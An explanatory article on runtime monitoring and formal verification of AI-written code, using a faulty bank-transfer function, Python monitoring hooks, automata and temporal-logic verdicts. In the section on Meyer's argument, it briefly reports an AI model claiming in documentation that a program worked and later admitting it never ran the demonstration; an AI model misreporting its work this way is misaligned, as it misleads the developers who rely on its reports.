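# Runtime monitoring of AI-generated code against formal invariants: what it costs, what it covers and how it differs from proof

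## Invariants, monitors and proofs

Runtime monitoring means watching a program while it runs and reporting when it breaks a rule written beforehand. Researchers also call it runtime verification, a name that goes back to a 2001 workshop. Some of the early tools came from NASA's Ames Research Center, where Klaus Havelund and Grigore Roșu worked on software for spacecraft and rovers. The main alternative is to prove from the program text, before running it, that no execution can break the rule. Both methods are older than the AI models that now write code, but those models have made the choice between them more pressing, because a proof takes a lot of work and a monitor covers only the runs that happen.

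### A function that moves money

A small example makes the terms easier to follow. Suppose that a programmer asks an AI model for a function that moves money between two accounts at a bank. The table `bal` holds the balance of every account as a whole number, `src` is the account that pays, `dst` is the account that receives and `amt` is the amount. The model writes four statements:

```
transfer(src, dst, amt):
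    x = bal[src]
    y = bal[dst]
    bal[src] = x - amt
    bal[dst] = y + amt
```

With 100 in account A and 50 in account B, the call `transfer(A, B, 30)` reads both balances, writes 70 to A and then writes 80 to B.

An *invariant* is a condition on a program's state that must hold at stated points of every execution. The bank has two invariants: the sum of all balances never changes, and no balance is negative. After the third statement, A has paid but B has not yet received the money, so the balances briefly add up to 120 instead of 150. This is not an error, so both invariants apply only when `transfer` starts and when it returns.

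The function also has a *precondition*, which requires the caller to pass an `amt` between 0 and `bal[src]`. A caller who requests 500 from an account that holds 100 has broken the precondition and is at fault for the resulting balance of −400. A *postcondition* states what the function must guarantee when it returns. The preconditions, postconditions and invariants of a function or data type make up its *contract*.

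The four statements contain a fault that appears only when `src` and `dst` are the same account. If an account with a balance of 100 transfers 30 to itself, it ends up with 130. The call meets the precondition, but the bank now holds 30 that nobody deposited.

Invariants in real software can be much harder to keep than the bank's. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of AI-written code with proofs, gives the example of the red-black tree, a search tree that stays balanced because every path from the root down to a leaf must pass the same number of nodes marked black. It is relatively easy to prove something about a rotation, which rearranges a few neighbouring nodes, but hard to prove that a whole insertion keeps the black count equal on every path, because the condition concerns the entire tree and the code touches only part of it. The bank's first invariant is similar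 on a small scale, since it covers all accounts while `transfer` writes to two at most.

### Watching one run

An *event* is one observed step of an execution together with its data, such as writing 70 to account A. An execution's *trace* is the sequence of events it produces. The trace of the transfer from A to B consists of the call with its three arguments, the two reads, the two writes and the return.

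A *runtime monitor* is code that observes an execution and reports whether it meets a specification. The simplest monitor for the bank adds up all balances when `transfer` starts and again when it returns, compares the two sums and checks for a negative balance. Other monitors check the order of events. In Java, a program that steps through a collection should confirm that another element exists each time before it fetches one. A monitor for that rule has to keep track of earlier events in the trace.

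A *checked execution* is a run in which the monitor evaluated every monitored invariant and none failed. The transfer of 30 from A to B is an example. A checked execution does not show that other runs are correct, so the fault in `transfer` could remain undetected through ten thousand checked executions between different accounts. When a customer transfers money to their own account, the monitor will report the broken sum, but only if it is still running.

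### Proving all runs

*Static verification* means proving from the program text, without running it, that every execution allowed by the assumptions meets the specification. A static verifier treats the accounts, the balances and the amount as unknowns, rather than using specific values such as a balance of 100 or an amount of 30, and has to show that the sum stays the same whatever they are. No such proof exists for `transfer`, because the sum can change in one case, when the two accounts are the same.

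A *verified program* is one with a machine-checked proof that all its executions meet the written specification, under stated assumptions. In the process Zhao and colleagues describe, an AI model receives a description in ordinary language, along with a formal specification and the function's signature (its name, inputs and outputs) written in a language built for proof, such as Dafny, Verus or Lean. The model must return the code and the material for the proof, including loop invariants and any auxiliary lemmas, and the verifier then accepts or rejects them.

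The written specification in that definition may be too weak to rule out wrong code. *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving*, an August 2026 lecture by Vesal Vojdani of the University of Tartu, uses the example of a function that should return the absolute value of a number. Its postcondition requires only that the result be at least zero, so Dafny accepts the correct code but also accepts code that returns zero for every input. The bank example has the same gap, because a version of `transfer` with an empty body preserves the sum and makes no balance negative. Ruling out that version takes a postcondition that requires the money to move.

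A proof's assumptions can also be wrong. Vojdani compared his proved absolute-value function with an ordinary Java version on 1,000 inputs and found one disagreement, at −2,147,483,648. The proof was sound for Dafny's integers, which have no upper limit. Java's standard integers have 32 bits and cannot hold 2,147,483,648, so the Java function returns the negative number unchanged.

Programmers can often write a contract once and use it with either a monitor, which evaluates it on each run, or a verifier, which proves it for all runs. Zhao and colleagues point out, however, that translating a specification into an executable check can weaken it, because a condition on infinitely many values has to become a condition on a few concrete ones. A sum over a bank's accounts is finite, so it can be translated without this loss.

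### More code than people can review

The usual safeguards for new code are human review and tests, and the volume of AI-written code strains human review. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, says in its filing for a stock-market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. The filing also puts the daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 average, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. These figures come from the company that sells Claude, and Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the prospectus does not define a "contribution" and that Anthropic acknowledges in it that no third party has verified several of the metrics. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai,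 said on 22 April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, as EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a firm that mandated AI use company-wide. Its developers came to submit 3.1 times as many pull requests (proposed changes that await approval) as in early 2025, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level. The load per reviewer doubled, and the firm kept pace by letting some work bypass human review. In a much larger sample of 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers now leave about half as many comments per thousand changed lines as in early 2024. This suggests that reviewers pay less attention but does not prove it,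 since a reviewer can read carefully without commenting.

Having another AI model review the code helps somewhat. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls human review a new bottleneck and estimates that an automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's own website. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, found no support for the idea that AI review removes the problem of review volume, although its correlations cannot establish causation.

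Tests have a different limitation because they only sample a program's behaviour. If a bank has 1,000 accounts and each test picks `src` and `dst` at random, on average one test in a thousand will pick the same account twice. A suite of 1,000 tests will miss the case with a probability of 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37%. A tester who thinks of the case can write a test for it in one line, but the model that wrote `transfer` did not handle it and may well omit it from the tests too.

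### Meyer's argument for an independent check

Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel around contracts, has made the best-known case for proof as the remedy. *AI for Software Engineering: From Probable to Provable* (Meyer, 2025) starts from the fact that a language model produces a likely answer to a prompt, and a likely program may still be wrong. This matters more for software than for most texts, because a program is useful only if it is correct or very close to it. Small error rates also compound. If each of a system's 1,000 modules has a 99.9% probability of being correct, the probability that all of them are correct is 37%, by the same arithmetic as for the test suite.

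That calculation assumes that modules fail independently. If errors cluster, the chance of a fully correct system is higher than 37%, and many bugs in real systems do little harm. Still, under Meyer's assumption, a 90% chance would require no more than about one bad module in 9,500, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish such a rate by reading code or sampling its behaviour.

Meyer's remedy is to have the model generate the program, state in formal contracts what the program must do, and use a proof tool to check the program against the contracts without running it. Vojdani takes up this argument, with the model proposing programs and an independent checker determining whether they are correct. He gives an example in which Claude Opus 4.8 wrote in a project's documentation that the program worked, then admitted when challenged that it had never run the demonstration.

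Someone still has to get the contract right, because a proof tool would pass the empty `transfer`. Meyer counts getting the contract right as a second obstacle, separate from the unreliability of the models. Writing a good prompt is a form of requirements engineering, the work of establishing what a system should do, and he ranks that among the hardest disciplines in software. The position paper *Vibe Coding Needs Vibe Reasoning* (2025) proposes that AI models turn a developer's stated wishes into formal specifications and explain each one in ordinary language, so that the developer can approve, reject or change it. The developer would therefore review a page of rules instead of the code. It is not known whether people catch a missing rule more reliably than a faulty line of code.

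Even if the model needs an independent check, that check doesn't have to be a proof. A runtime monitor is just as independent of the model that wrote the code, and it can be used where nobody has found a proof. Only a tiny fraction of software is formally verified, because verification takes far more human labour than programming, according to Bursuc and colleagues (2025) in *A benchmark for vericoding*. They expect AI models to reduce that labour sharply by writing the proofs as well, which would shrink the main advantage of monitors. For now, a developer has to weigh a monitor, which takes less work but checks only some runs, against a proof, which takes more work but gives a guarantee for all of them. The choice depends on how much overhead monitors add in practice, what they catch, and how much a proof of AI-written code really covers.

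### The kinds of evidence

No single study settles all of that. A precise measurement of what a monitor costs, for example, is no help in judging whether it catches anything. The evidence comes in seven kinds:

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Which specifications can a finite trace confirm or refute, whatever the program? | How often do real programs break them? |
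| Timing experiments | How long does a single check take on a given machine? | How much slower does a whole program become? |
| Large-scale measurement | How much longer do whole programs run with a monitor, and how widely does this vary? | Are the faults that the monitor finds worth the time? |
| Detection experiments | What share of known or deliberately planted faults do the checks catch on the chosen inputs? | What share would they catch of faults that nobody has found yet? |
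| Case studies of proved code | What did a particular proof cover, and which faults remained outside it? | How would an average project fare? |
| Combined methods | How many runtime checks can a verifier make unnecessary, and how much time does that save? | Is the specification itself right? |
| Running systems | Can people keep a monitor switched on under real use, and what does it report? | What happens on inputs that no user has yet supplied? |

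## How a monitor checks an executed statement

A monitor for the bank checks whether a particular call of `transfer` obeys a written rule, such as "the sum of all balances never changes". Someone first chooses the events that matter to the rule. *Instrumentation*, which is whatever makes a running program report its steps, then sends those events to the monitor. At each event, the monitor collects the part of the program's state that the rule mentions, evaluates the condition, and either lets the program continue or reports a violation. Some monitors also stop the program after a violation.

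### One transfer, statement by statement

Suppose the monitor treats every executed statement as an event, and a customer again sends 30 from A to B. The monitor adds up the balances when `transfer` starts and stores the total. It then adds up the balances again after each statement.

| Moment | A | B | Sum | Is the sum still 150? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `transfer` starts | 100 | 50 | 150 | yes |
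| after `x = bal[src]` | 100 | 50 | 150 | yes |
| after `y = bal[dst]` | 100 | 50 | 150 | yes |
| after `bal[src] = x - amt` | 70 | 50 | 120 | no |
| after `bal[dst] = y + amt` | 70 | 80 | 150 | yes |

The monitor raises a false alarm after the third statement. The bank's other invariant, that no balance is negative, holds at all five moments and would hold throughout any call that meets the precondition, so a monitor could check it after every statement without raising a false alarm. How often to check depends on the invariant as well as the program.

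The usual remedy is to check only at function boundaries, as the simple monitor described earlier does. This removes the false alarm and still catches a transfer from an account to itself.

If `transfer` called a second monitored function between its two writes, perhaps to notify the customer, a check at the start of that function would find 120 again. To avoid this, the monitor must limit its checks to the points where control enters the bank's code from outside or leaves it. A server's main function may loop for months without returning, so the programmer can attach the check to the loop instead. *SV-LIB 1.0* (Beyer, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) defines a common input format for static verifiers in which a condition attached to a loop applies each time the program evaluates the loop's own condition, rather than only once on entry.

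Another remedy is to mark the two writes as an atomic block, which the monitor treats as a single step and checks only after the second write. This helps in a long function. If one call processes 10,000 transfers, a check after each block identifies the transfer that broke the sum, while a check at the return shows only that one of them did. But the mark only turns off the check between the two writes and does not keep other threads out. If another thread adds up the bank's deposits between the writes, it gets 120, and the monitor misses a real fault. The programmer also needs a lock around the block.

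### Where the events come from

The most direct instrumentation is extra code in the program itself:

```
transfer(src, dst, amt):
    old_sum = sum of bal
    x = bal[src]
    y = bal[dst]
    bal[src] = x - amt
    bal[dst] = y + amt
    assert sum of bal == old_sum
    assert no entry of bal < 0
```

A programmer can write these lines by hand, or a tool can insert them into the source or into the bytecode, the compact instructions that a virtual machine executes. Ahrendt, Artho and colleagues (2019) write in *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI*, a survey of the field, that inserted code can reach almost any data in the program and that a tool can apply one rule consistently across a large codebase. They warn that capturing everything without altering what the program does is difficult. For example, a function with three `return` statements needs the final checks before each of them.

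Two less invasive methods capture less information. A wrapper around a library function can intercept each call and its return, but nothing that happens in between. Using the program's existing logs requires no new tools, but the logs may lack the data needed to check the rule.

Many interpreters and virtual machines also have hooks that let a tool receive events without changing the program. With Python's older hook, `sys.settrace`, a tool registers a function that the interpreter calls as the program enters functions, moves from line to line and returns. Debuggers have long relied on this hook, although it makes programs much slower. In *PEP 669*, the proposal for a replacement, Shannon (2021) wrote that debuggers and profilers commonly slow Python programs by an order of magnitude.

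The replacement, Python's *sys.monitoring*, arrived in version 3.12. It lets a tool choose the kinds of event it wants and the functions it wants them from. A boundary monitor for the bank takes a few lines, if `bal` is a Python dictionary:

```
import sys
mon, saved = sys.monitoring, []

def on_start(code, offset):
    saved.append(sum(bal.values()))

def on_return(code, offset, result):
    if sum(bal.values()) != saved.pop():
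        print("the sum of the balances changed")

mon.use_tool_id(3, "bank monitor")
mon.register_callback(3, mon.events.PY_START, on_start)
mon.register_callback(3, mon.events.PY_RETURN, on_return)
mon.set_local_events(3, transfer.__code__,
                     mon.events.PY_START | mon.events.PY_RETURN)
```

The last statement enables two events only for `transfer`. When `transfer` starts, the interpreter calls `on_start`, which stores 150. Just before `transfer` returns, the interpreter calls `on_return`, which computes 150 again and prints nothing.

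This monitor misses violations when `transfer` exits with an exception. Suppose the bank refuses writes to a frozen account and B is frozen. The fourth statement then raises an exception after A has already paid 30. Because `transfer` never returns, `on_return` doesn't run and the monitor doesn't report the missing 30. Python reports such an exit as a separate event, `PY_UNWIND`, which needs its own callback.

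Checks on individual statements use the `LINE` event, which occurs before a line runs. The monitor can therefore detect the 120 left by the third statement at the event for the fourth. No `LINE` event follows the fourth statement, so the monitor must use the return event to check its effect. Lines only approximate statements, because two statements on the same line produce a single event.

The interpreter passes the callback for a `LINE` event a reference to the function's code and a line number, but no variables, so the monitor has to look those up. `bal` is a global variable and easy to reach, but `x` and `y` exist only in the frame, the record of local variables that the interpreter keeps for each active call. *SpaceTime Programming* (Doderlein, Khelladi and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorder built on these hooks that saves variables at every call or every line. To avoid saving all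 global variables each time, the recorder searches the bytecode of the function, and of the functions it calls, for the ones they load. A monitor can also limit which variables it reads, because an invariant names the ones it depends on.

A callback can also return `DISABLE`, which turns off further events of its kind at that place in the code. This suits a tool that only records which lines have run, since it needs to see each line once. An invariant monitor can't turn off events after the first one, because a later run of the same line may break the invariant. For example, the ten-thousandth transfer may be the first one from an account to itself.

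Ahrendt and colleagues rate hooks in the execution environment as typically the way to observe a program with the least overhead, which seems to conflict with Shannon's order-of-magnitude slowdown. The difference is probably due to the language the monitor is written in. The interfaces that Ahrendt and colleagues describe, such as the one for Java's virtual machine, usually require monitoring code to be written in the same language as the virtual machine. The callbacks above are ordinary Python, so the interpreter has to execute them at every event, along with the program.

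Finally, the monitor can run as a separate process, such as a debugger. *Interactive Runtime Verification* (Jakse, Falcone and colleagues, 2017) turns the debugger GDB into a monitor that sets breakpoints on function calls and watchpoints on variables, and removes them once they can no longer affect a verdict. If the rule concerns messages, the monitor can sit on the connection and needs no access to the program's memory. *From High-Level Types to Low-Level Monitors* (Amorim, Gazzillo and colleagues, 2026) places a monitor called Platum between a drone and its ground station. The two exchange messages in a standard format called MAVLink, and Platum passes on only those that fit the rules. The operator doesn't have to change the drone's software, but Platum cannot check anything that the messages leave out.

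### Waiting for the verdict

A *synchronous* monitor makes the program wait at each event until the check is done. The inserted assertions and Python callbacks above work this way. An *asynchronous* monitor takes events from a buffer and checks them at its own pace while the program keeps running.

*A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques* (Cassar, Francalanza and colleagues, 2017) compares the options using a system with several concurrent components and the rule that no user may make a transaction before logging in. In the strictest version, every component halts whenever any of them produces an event. A less strict version halts only the component that produced the event. A fully asynchronous monitor halts nothing, and in the survey's example the offending component has already moved on to its next action, a login, by the time the monitor detects the forbidden transaction.

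A late verdict could cost the bank money. A customer with 100 sends 30 to their own account, sees a balance of 130 and withdraws all of it in cash. If the monitor reads the events a minute later, it will correctly report that the sum changed, but the bank will already have lost the 30.

Cassar and colleagues also describe a compromise that blocks a component only at events that could complete a violation. A login can't break their rule, so it goes through at once, while a transaction waits for the monitor to catch up. The bank could similarly let transfers run freely and hold back only withdrawals. Another compromise lets the programmer place checkpoints at moments when the system doesn't need to respond quickly. Tighter synchronisation generally gives the monitor more control but slows the program more.

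A monitor can also work offline, checking a recorded trace after the program has finished. This disturbs the program least and allows checks that read the trace backwards, but it can't prevent violations. Cassar and colleagues consider it best suited to systems that people already have good reason to trust.

Even a synchronous check can come too late to prevent damage. If the bank's monitor finds a wrong sum when `transfer` returns, both writes have already happened. Stopping the program there leaves the account at 130, and someone has to undo the transfer. A precondition avoids this problem because the monitor checks it before the function changes anything. Platum also avoids it by holding each message from the ground station until the check is complete, so a message that breaks the rules never reaches the drone.

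### Conditions on a state

The bank's invariants are *state conditions*, which the monitor can evaluate from the program's data at one moment. "No balance is negative" implicitly quantifies over every account, so the monitor checks it with a loop over the table. If the bank has a million accounts, the monitor reads a million balances to check a transfer that changed two.

Many postconditions compare the state when a function returns with the state when it was called. The rule that the paying account must lose exactly `amt` is written `bal[src] == old(bal[src]) - amt`, where `old` refers to the value before the call. Dafny and the Java Modeling Language both have this construct. Beyer and colleagues generalise it to let a condition refer to a variable's value when execution last reached a marked statement. A static verifier treats an old value as one more unknown in a formula, but a monitor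 has to save the actual data at the start, even though the check may turn out not to need them.

To check a single balance, the monitor only has to copy one number before the statement runs. The rule that no other account changes requires a copy of the whole table and a loop that compares it with the new one. The copy is easy to get wrong in a language like Python, where `old_bal = bal` gives the dictionary a second name instead of copying it. The loop would then compare the dictionary with itself, and the monitor would approve every transfer, including those that change other people's accounts.

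### Conditions on the order of events

Rules about the order of events, such as the earlier one for Java collections, need a different mechanism. Take the rule that a program must not write to a file after closing it. A tool can compile this rule into an automaton, a small machine that is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them as events arrive:

| Current state | Next state after a write | Next state after a close |
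|---|---|---|
| open | open | closed |
| closed | violation | closed |
| violation | violation | violation |

Suppose a program opens a file, writes to it, closes it and writes again. The automaton starts in the state "open", stays there at the first write, moves to "closed" and reaches "violation" at the second write. The monitor stores only the current state and does one table lookup per event, however long the trace becomes. If no forbidden write occurs, the monitor may run forever without a verdict.

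A single automaton can't correctly monitor a program that uses two files. If the program closes file F and then writes to file G, which is still open, the automaton is in its "closed" state and falsely reports a violation. If the automaton returned to "open" whenever the program opened a file, it would miss a real violation when the program closed F, opened G and then wrote to F.

The monitor therefore needs one automaton per file. Jakse and colleagues use a method called trace slicing, in which the monitor passes each event to the automaton for the object that the event concerns. It creates an automaton when an object first appears. In a program that creates millions of short-lived objects, the monitor also has to discard automata it no longer needs, or it will run out of memory.

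Some order rules also involve numbers. Jakse and colleagues monitor a queue of limited size with an automaton that carries two variables, the number of elements in the queue and the maximum allowed. Each transition has a guard, a condition that must hold before the automaton can take that transition. Adding an element is acceptable only while the count is below the maximum, and removing one only while the count is above zero.

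Platum builds its drone monitors in the same way. To upload a flight plan, the ground station announces the number of waypoints, the drone requests them one at a time, and an acknowledgement ends the exchange once all have arrived. Amorim and colleagues cite a bug report about ArduPilot, a widely used autopilot program, in which a drone could accept fewer waypoints than the station had announced and then fly a mixture of the new plan and an old one. A monitor that checks for physically abnormal flight would not detect this, because the drone flies normally along the wrong route.

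The engineer describes the exchange in F\*, a language for writing programs with proofs. Types in F\* can include conditions. The type of the announced number, for example, allows only integers that are at least 1 and below a limit. C has no such types, so Platum separates the condition from the type and writes it into the generated C code as an `if` statement. Platum also turns each point in the exchange into a numbered state and stores the position in the list of waypoints as a counter. When a message arrives, the C code looks up the current state, tests the condition and either advances or reports a violation. The code never requests extra memory while it runs, so it suits the small processors on drones.

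### What never reaches the monitor

A monitor can only check what the instrumentation reports, and the instrumentation often misses what happens inside libraries. Many Python libraries consist largely of compiled C code. Python can report that the program called a C function and that the function returned, but it produces no `LINE` events inside it. The effect depends on the rule. If a C library changes a balance, the bank's monitor will still detect the change at the next boundary, because it adds up the actual balances. The file automaton tracks the file only through events, so if a library closes the file without producing one, the automaton stays in "open" and accepts every later write.

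Some clauses of a specification can't run. A proof may rely on *ghost state*, variables that exist in the specification and proof but not in the compiled program. The bank's specification might use a ghost variable for all the money ever deposited. The proof can refer to it, but a monitor can't read it unless someone writes code to keep that total up to date. A monitor also can't test a condition on every integer, and even the 32-bit integers number more than four billion, too many to try at each call.

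A contract written for proof can't always be checked at runtime. AutoProof, the static verifier for Meyer's language Eiffel, accepts only "model-based" contracts, which describe data structures through mathematical objects that the verifier defines by axioms. *Large Language Models and Language Server Protocol* (Schena, Mustafin and Kotovich, 2026) points out that these contracts are not executable, so a team that writes its contracts for AutoProof can't simply turn them on as runtime checks where a proof fails.

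Eiffel's ordinary contracts run as assertions during development and testing, when the program checks a function's precondition just before each call. The finalized version that users receive omits them. Python similarly drops its `assert` statements when someone runs a program with the `-O` option.

### Errors in the monitor itself

A monitor is a program too, and it can have bugs, as the dictionary that nobody copied shows. Generating the monitor from a specification removes such mistakes if the generator is correct. Amorim and colleagues argue informally that Platum is, but leave to future work a formal proof that the C monitor accepts only the message sequences that the specification allows. Platum also checks the specification before it writes any C, for instance to make sure that the exchange can't get stuck and that every transition leads to an existing state. The paper's title refers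 to "verified runtime checkers", but so far the automatic verification covers the structure of the specification and not the behaviour of the C code.

Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025) provide a proof of this kind for a different generator in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*. NASA uses Copilot, a language for writing monitors, on experimental drones and rovers. A Copilot monitor describes streams of values over time, and a compiler translates it into C. Proving the whole compiler correct would have taken years, so Scott and colleagues built CopilotVerifier, which produces a new proof for each monitor after compilation. The project took just under a year.

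The running example is a thermostat. The monitor averages the last five temperatures, calls `heaton` when the average is below 18 °C and calls `heatoff` when it is above 21 °C. In Copilot, the temperatures form an endless stream. The C version stores only an array of five numbers and an index that marks the oldest one, which a function called `step` replaces with the newest. All five numbers start at 19.5 °C. A reading of 38.2 °C raises the average to 23.2 °C, so the monitor calls `heatoff`. A further reading of 5.9 °C lowers the average to 20.5 °C, so the monitor calls neither function.

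CopilotVerifier proves that the two versions always agree using a *bisimulation*, a step-by-step correspondence between two systems. It first shows that the five numbers in the C array equal the first five values of the stream. It then assumes that the array and the stream agree at an arbitrary later moment, with unknown temperatures, and shows that they still agree after one more step and that both versions call the same functions with the same arguments. Because the versions agree at the start and each step preserves that agreement, they agree at every step.

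For the thermostat, the first part takes five small proofs and the second takes 44. Of the 44, ten compare values, 30 show that the C code never reads or writes outside the array, and four concern the calls to `heaton` and `heatoff`. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true, does these proofs automatically.

CopilotVerifier found errors when its developers ran it on Copilot's own test examples. Some of the generated C code used memory unsafely. In another case, the sign function returned 0 for an input of zero in Copilot but 1 in the generated C. A monitor that relied on this function could have given a wrong verdict whenever the function's input was zero. The Copilot developers have since fixed these errors.

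The proof relies on tools and assumptions that it does not prove, called its trusted base. These include the C compiler Clang and the tool's models of what C and Copilot programs mean. Scott and colleagues also assume that user-supplied functions such as `heaton` do not overwrite the monitor's memory. By default, the tool does not model how arithmetic on decimal numbers works, and proves only that both versions perform the same operations in the same order. A team at NASA's Langley Research Center that flew Copilot monitors on drones supported the proof with randomized tests of the monitors' running time, memory use and resistance to crashes.

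CopilotVerifier also doesn't check whether the Copilot text matches what the programmer intended. If a programmer types 81 instead of 18, the tool will prove that the C code turns the heating on whenever the average is below 81 °C.

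## What theory says a finite run can show

Suppose the bank's monitor checks both invariants when `transfer` starts and when it returns, and the call `transfer(A, B, 30)` passes. The pass shows that, in that run, the sum was the same at those two moments and no balance was negative at either. It shows nothing about the moments in between, rules that nobody wrote down or any other call. If its assumptions are true, a proof would establish that every call that meets the precondition and starts with no negative balance returns with the sum unchanged and no negative balance.

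Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, treat a specification as a set of acceptable executions. A monitor checks whether one execution belongs to that set, while a model checker, a static verifier that explores every state a system can reach, checks whether all of the system's executions do. Checking one execution is usually far easier computationally and requires no model of the system.

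### The transfer fault on paper

Let S be the sum of all balances before the call, a the balance of `src` and b the balance of `dst`. `src` and `dst` may or may not be the same account, so the verifier has to cover both cases.

If the accounts differ, the third statement writes a − amt to one and the fourth writes b + amt to the other, so the new sum is S − amt + amt = S.

If the two accounts are the same, both reads return a. The third statement writes a − amt, and the fourth overwrites it with a + amt, so the new sum is S + amt.

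The verifier can't prove that the sum never changes, because `S + amt` equals `S` only when `amt` is zero, and the precondition allows larger amounts. It can still prove that no balance becomes negative, because the precondition keeps `a − amt` at zero or above and the other two results only add to a balance.

There are two easy repairs. The programmer can add `src != dst` to the precondition, which obliges every caller to make sure that the accounts differ. Or the function can read the second balance after it has written the first:

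```
bal[src] = bal[src] - amt
bal[dst] = bal[dst] + amt
```

With a single account, the balance now goes from a to a − amt and back to a, so the sum is S in both cases.

A monitor, by contrast, can detect the original fault only if a self-transfer with `amt` above zero actually runs, since a self-transfer of zero passes every check.

### What a clean record is worth

Let p be the probability that a call is a self-transfer of a positive amount. If the calls are independent, the probability that n calls all avoid the fault is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, as with the random tests of `transfer` earlier. For p = 1/10,000, the chance that the monitor finds nothing is about 37% after 10,000 calls and 5% after 30,000.

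In practice nobody knows p, but the same formula gives an upper bound for it. The idea is to find the value of p at which a clean record of n calls would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 30,000 clean calls, the bank can say with 95% confidence that p is at most 1 in 10,000. If it handles a million transfers a day, it could still have 100 faulty ones daily. Lowering the bound to 1 in a million would take three million clean calls.

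The rule also assumes that future calls resemble past ones. Suppose the bank launches a new payment screen that by default fills in the customer's own account as both payer and recipient. Self-transfers could suddenly become common, and the old record would no longer bound p. The calls may also not be independent. If 20,000 of the 30,000 calls came from one company's standing order, they were never going to include a self-transfer and shouldn't count as 20,000 separate trials.

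Unlike a proof, the bound gives no assurance against an adversary. A customer who discovers that self-transfers create money will make only self-transfers, so p is 1 for that customer's calls, however many honest transfers came before.

This matters most to a team that wants to switch off its monitor after a month without violations, because a monitor left running reports the first faulty call whatever the value of p.

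### Safety and liveness

The rules so far have concerned calls that return, but many programs, such as servers, are meant to run indefinitely. What a monitor can find out about these programs depends on the kind of rule. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) models an execution as an infinite sequence of states. If a program stops, its final state repeats forever. A *property* is a set of such sequences.

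A *safety property* rules out some "bad thing". Every execution that violates it has a finite prefix (an initial part) after which no continuation can satisfy the property. "No balance is ever negative at a return" is a safety property because a later deposit doesn't undo the violation.

A *liveness property* requires some "good thing" to happen eventually. Every finite prefix has at least one continuation that satisfies it. "Every transfer request eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property, because the answer could still arrive however long the customer has waited.

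Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For any property P, the safety part contains every execution whose prefixes can each be extended to an execution in P. The liveness part contains every execution except those in the safety part but not in P, so the executions in both parts are exactly those in P.

The second part is a liveness property because every prefix has a continuation in it. If a prefix can be continued into P, that continuation is in the second part. If it can't, all its continuations lie outside the safety part and therefore inside the second part.

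For `transfer`, the property "it returns with the sum unchanged" combines partial correctness ("if it returns, the sum is unchanged") with termination ("it returns"). A monitor can catch a violation of partial correctness but not of termination.

Safety and liveness can both be proved, but they need different arguments. For safety, the prover shows that a condition holds at the start and that every step preserves it. For liveness, it typically shows that some quantity, such as the number of transfers left in a batch, falls with each step and cannot fall forever.

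### True, false and not yet known

A monitor that watches an unfinished execution needs a third verdict. Bauer and colleagues define the three as follows:

- *False*, if no continuation of the trace so far satisfies the specification.
- *True*, if every continuation satisfies it.
- *Inconclusive*, in all other cases.

They write specifications in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on", F means "at some step from now on" and U means "until". The earlier rule about logins becomes (¬transaction) U login, which requires a login at some point and no transaction before it. If a transaction comes first, the verdict is false whatever happens next. The verdict is true if the login comes first, and inconclusive before either event. Bauer and colleagues argue that a logic with only two values would mislead here by forcing a premature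 answer.

A monitor can compute these verdicts by formula progression, rewriting the formula after each event into what the rest of the trace must satisfy. A transaction turns the login rule into "false", a login turns it into "true", and any other event leaves it unchanged. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) proves this technique sound and complete up to finite traces. It also gives a new proof of Alpern and Schneider's theorem, starting from "definitive" prefixes, which are those that already settle the verdict.

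For some formulas, a run can reach a point from which no finite continuation will produce a verdict of true or false. Bauer and colleagues call the prefix up to that point "ugly". A formula is *monitorable* if it has no ugly prefixes, so a verdict always remains possible.

| Formula | Meaning | Can a finite trace refute it? | Can a finite trace confirm it? | Monitorable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G p | p holds at every step | yes | no | yes |
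| F p | p holds at some step | no | yes | yes |
| (¬p) U r | r occurs, and p does not occur before it | yes, if p comes first | yes | yes |
| GF p | p holds infinitely often | no | no | no |

If p means "no balance is negative", G p is monitorable because a negative balance could always appear later and prove a violation. If p instead means "the bank reconciles its books", GF p requires the bank to keep reconciling them forever. Every finite trace is compatible with both satisfying and violating this rule, since the bank could stop or start reconciling at any later point. A monitor for GF p can therefore never reach a verdict.

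A monitorable property is not guaranteed to get a verdict. F p is monitorable because a monitor can confirm it when p happens, but if p never happens, the monitor stays inconclusive forever. Bollig's lecture notes, *Runtime Verification* (2026), also list F p ∨ G r as monitorable. If p occurs at any point, the formula is true, but if p never occurs, no finite trace is enough to determine whether the formula is true or false.

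Bauer and colleagues tested their method on a public collection of specifications from real system designs. Of the 97 usable LTL formulas, 54 were monitorable. The other 43 (44 elsewhere in the paper) each produced a monitor with a single state that always outputs "inconclusive". *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2020) cites the non-monitorable share as 44% and proposes a richer set of verdicts to extract information from more formulas. The collection wasn't written with monitors in mind, so people who write rules for a monitor could well end up with a larger share that are monitorable.

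Adding a deadline often makes an unmonitorable property monitorable. For example, "every request eventually gets an answer" becomes a safety property when changed to "every request gets an answer within five seconds", since a request still open after five seconds violates it. The monitor needs a timer to detect this, because a stuck program may produce no further events to trigger a check.

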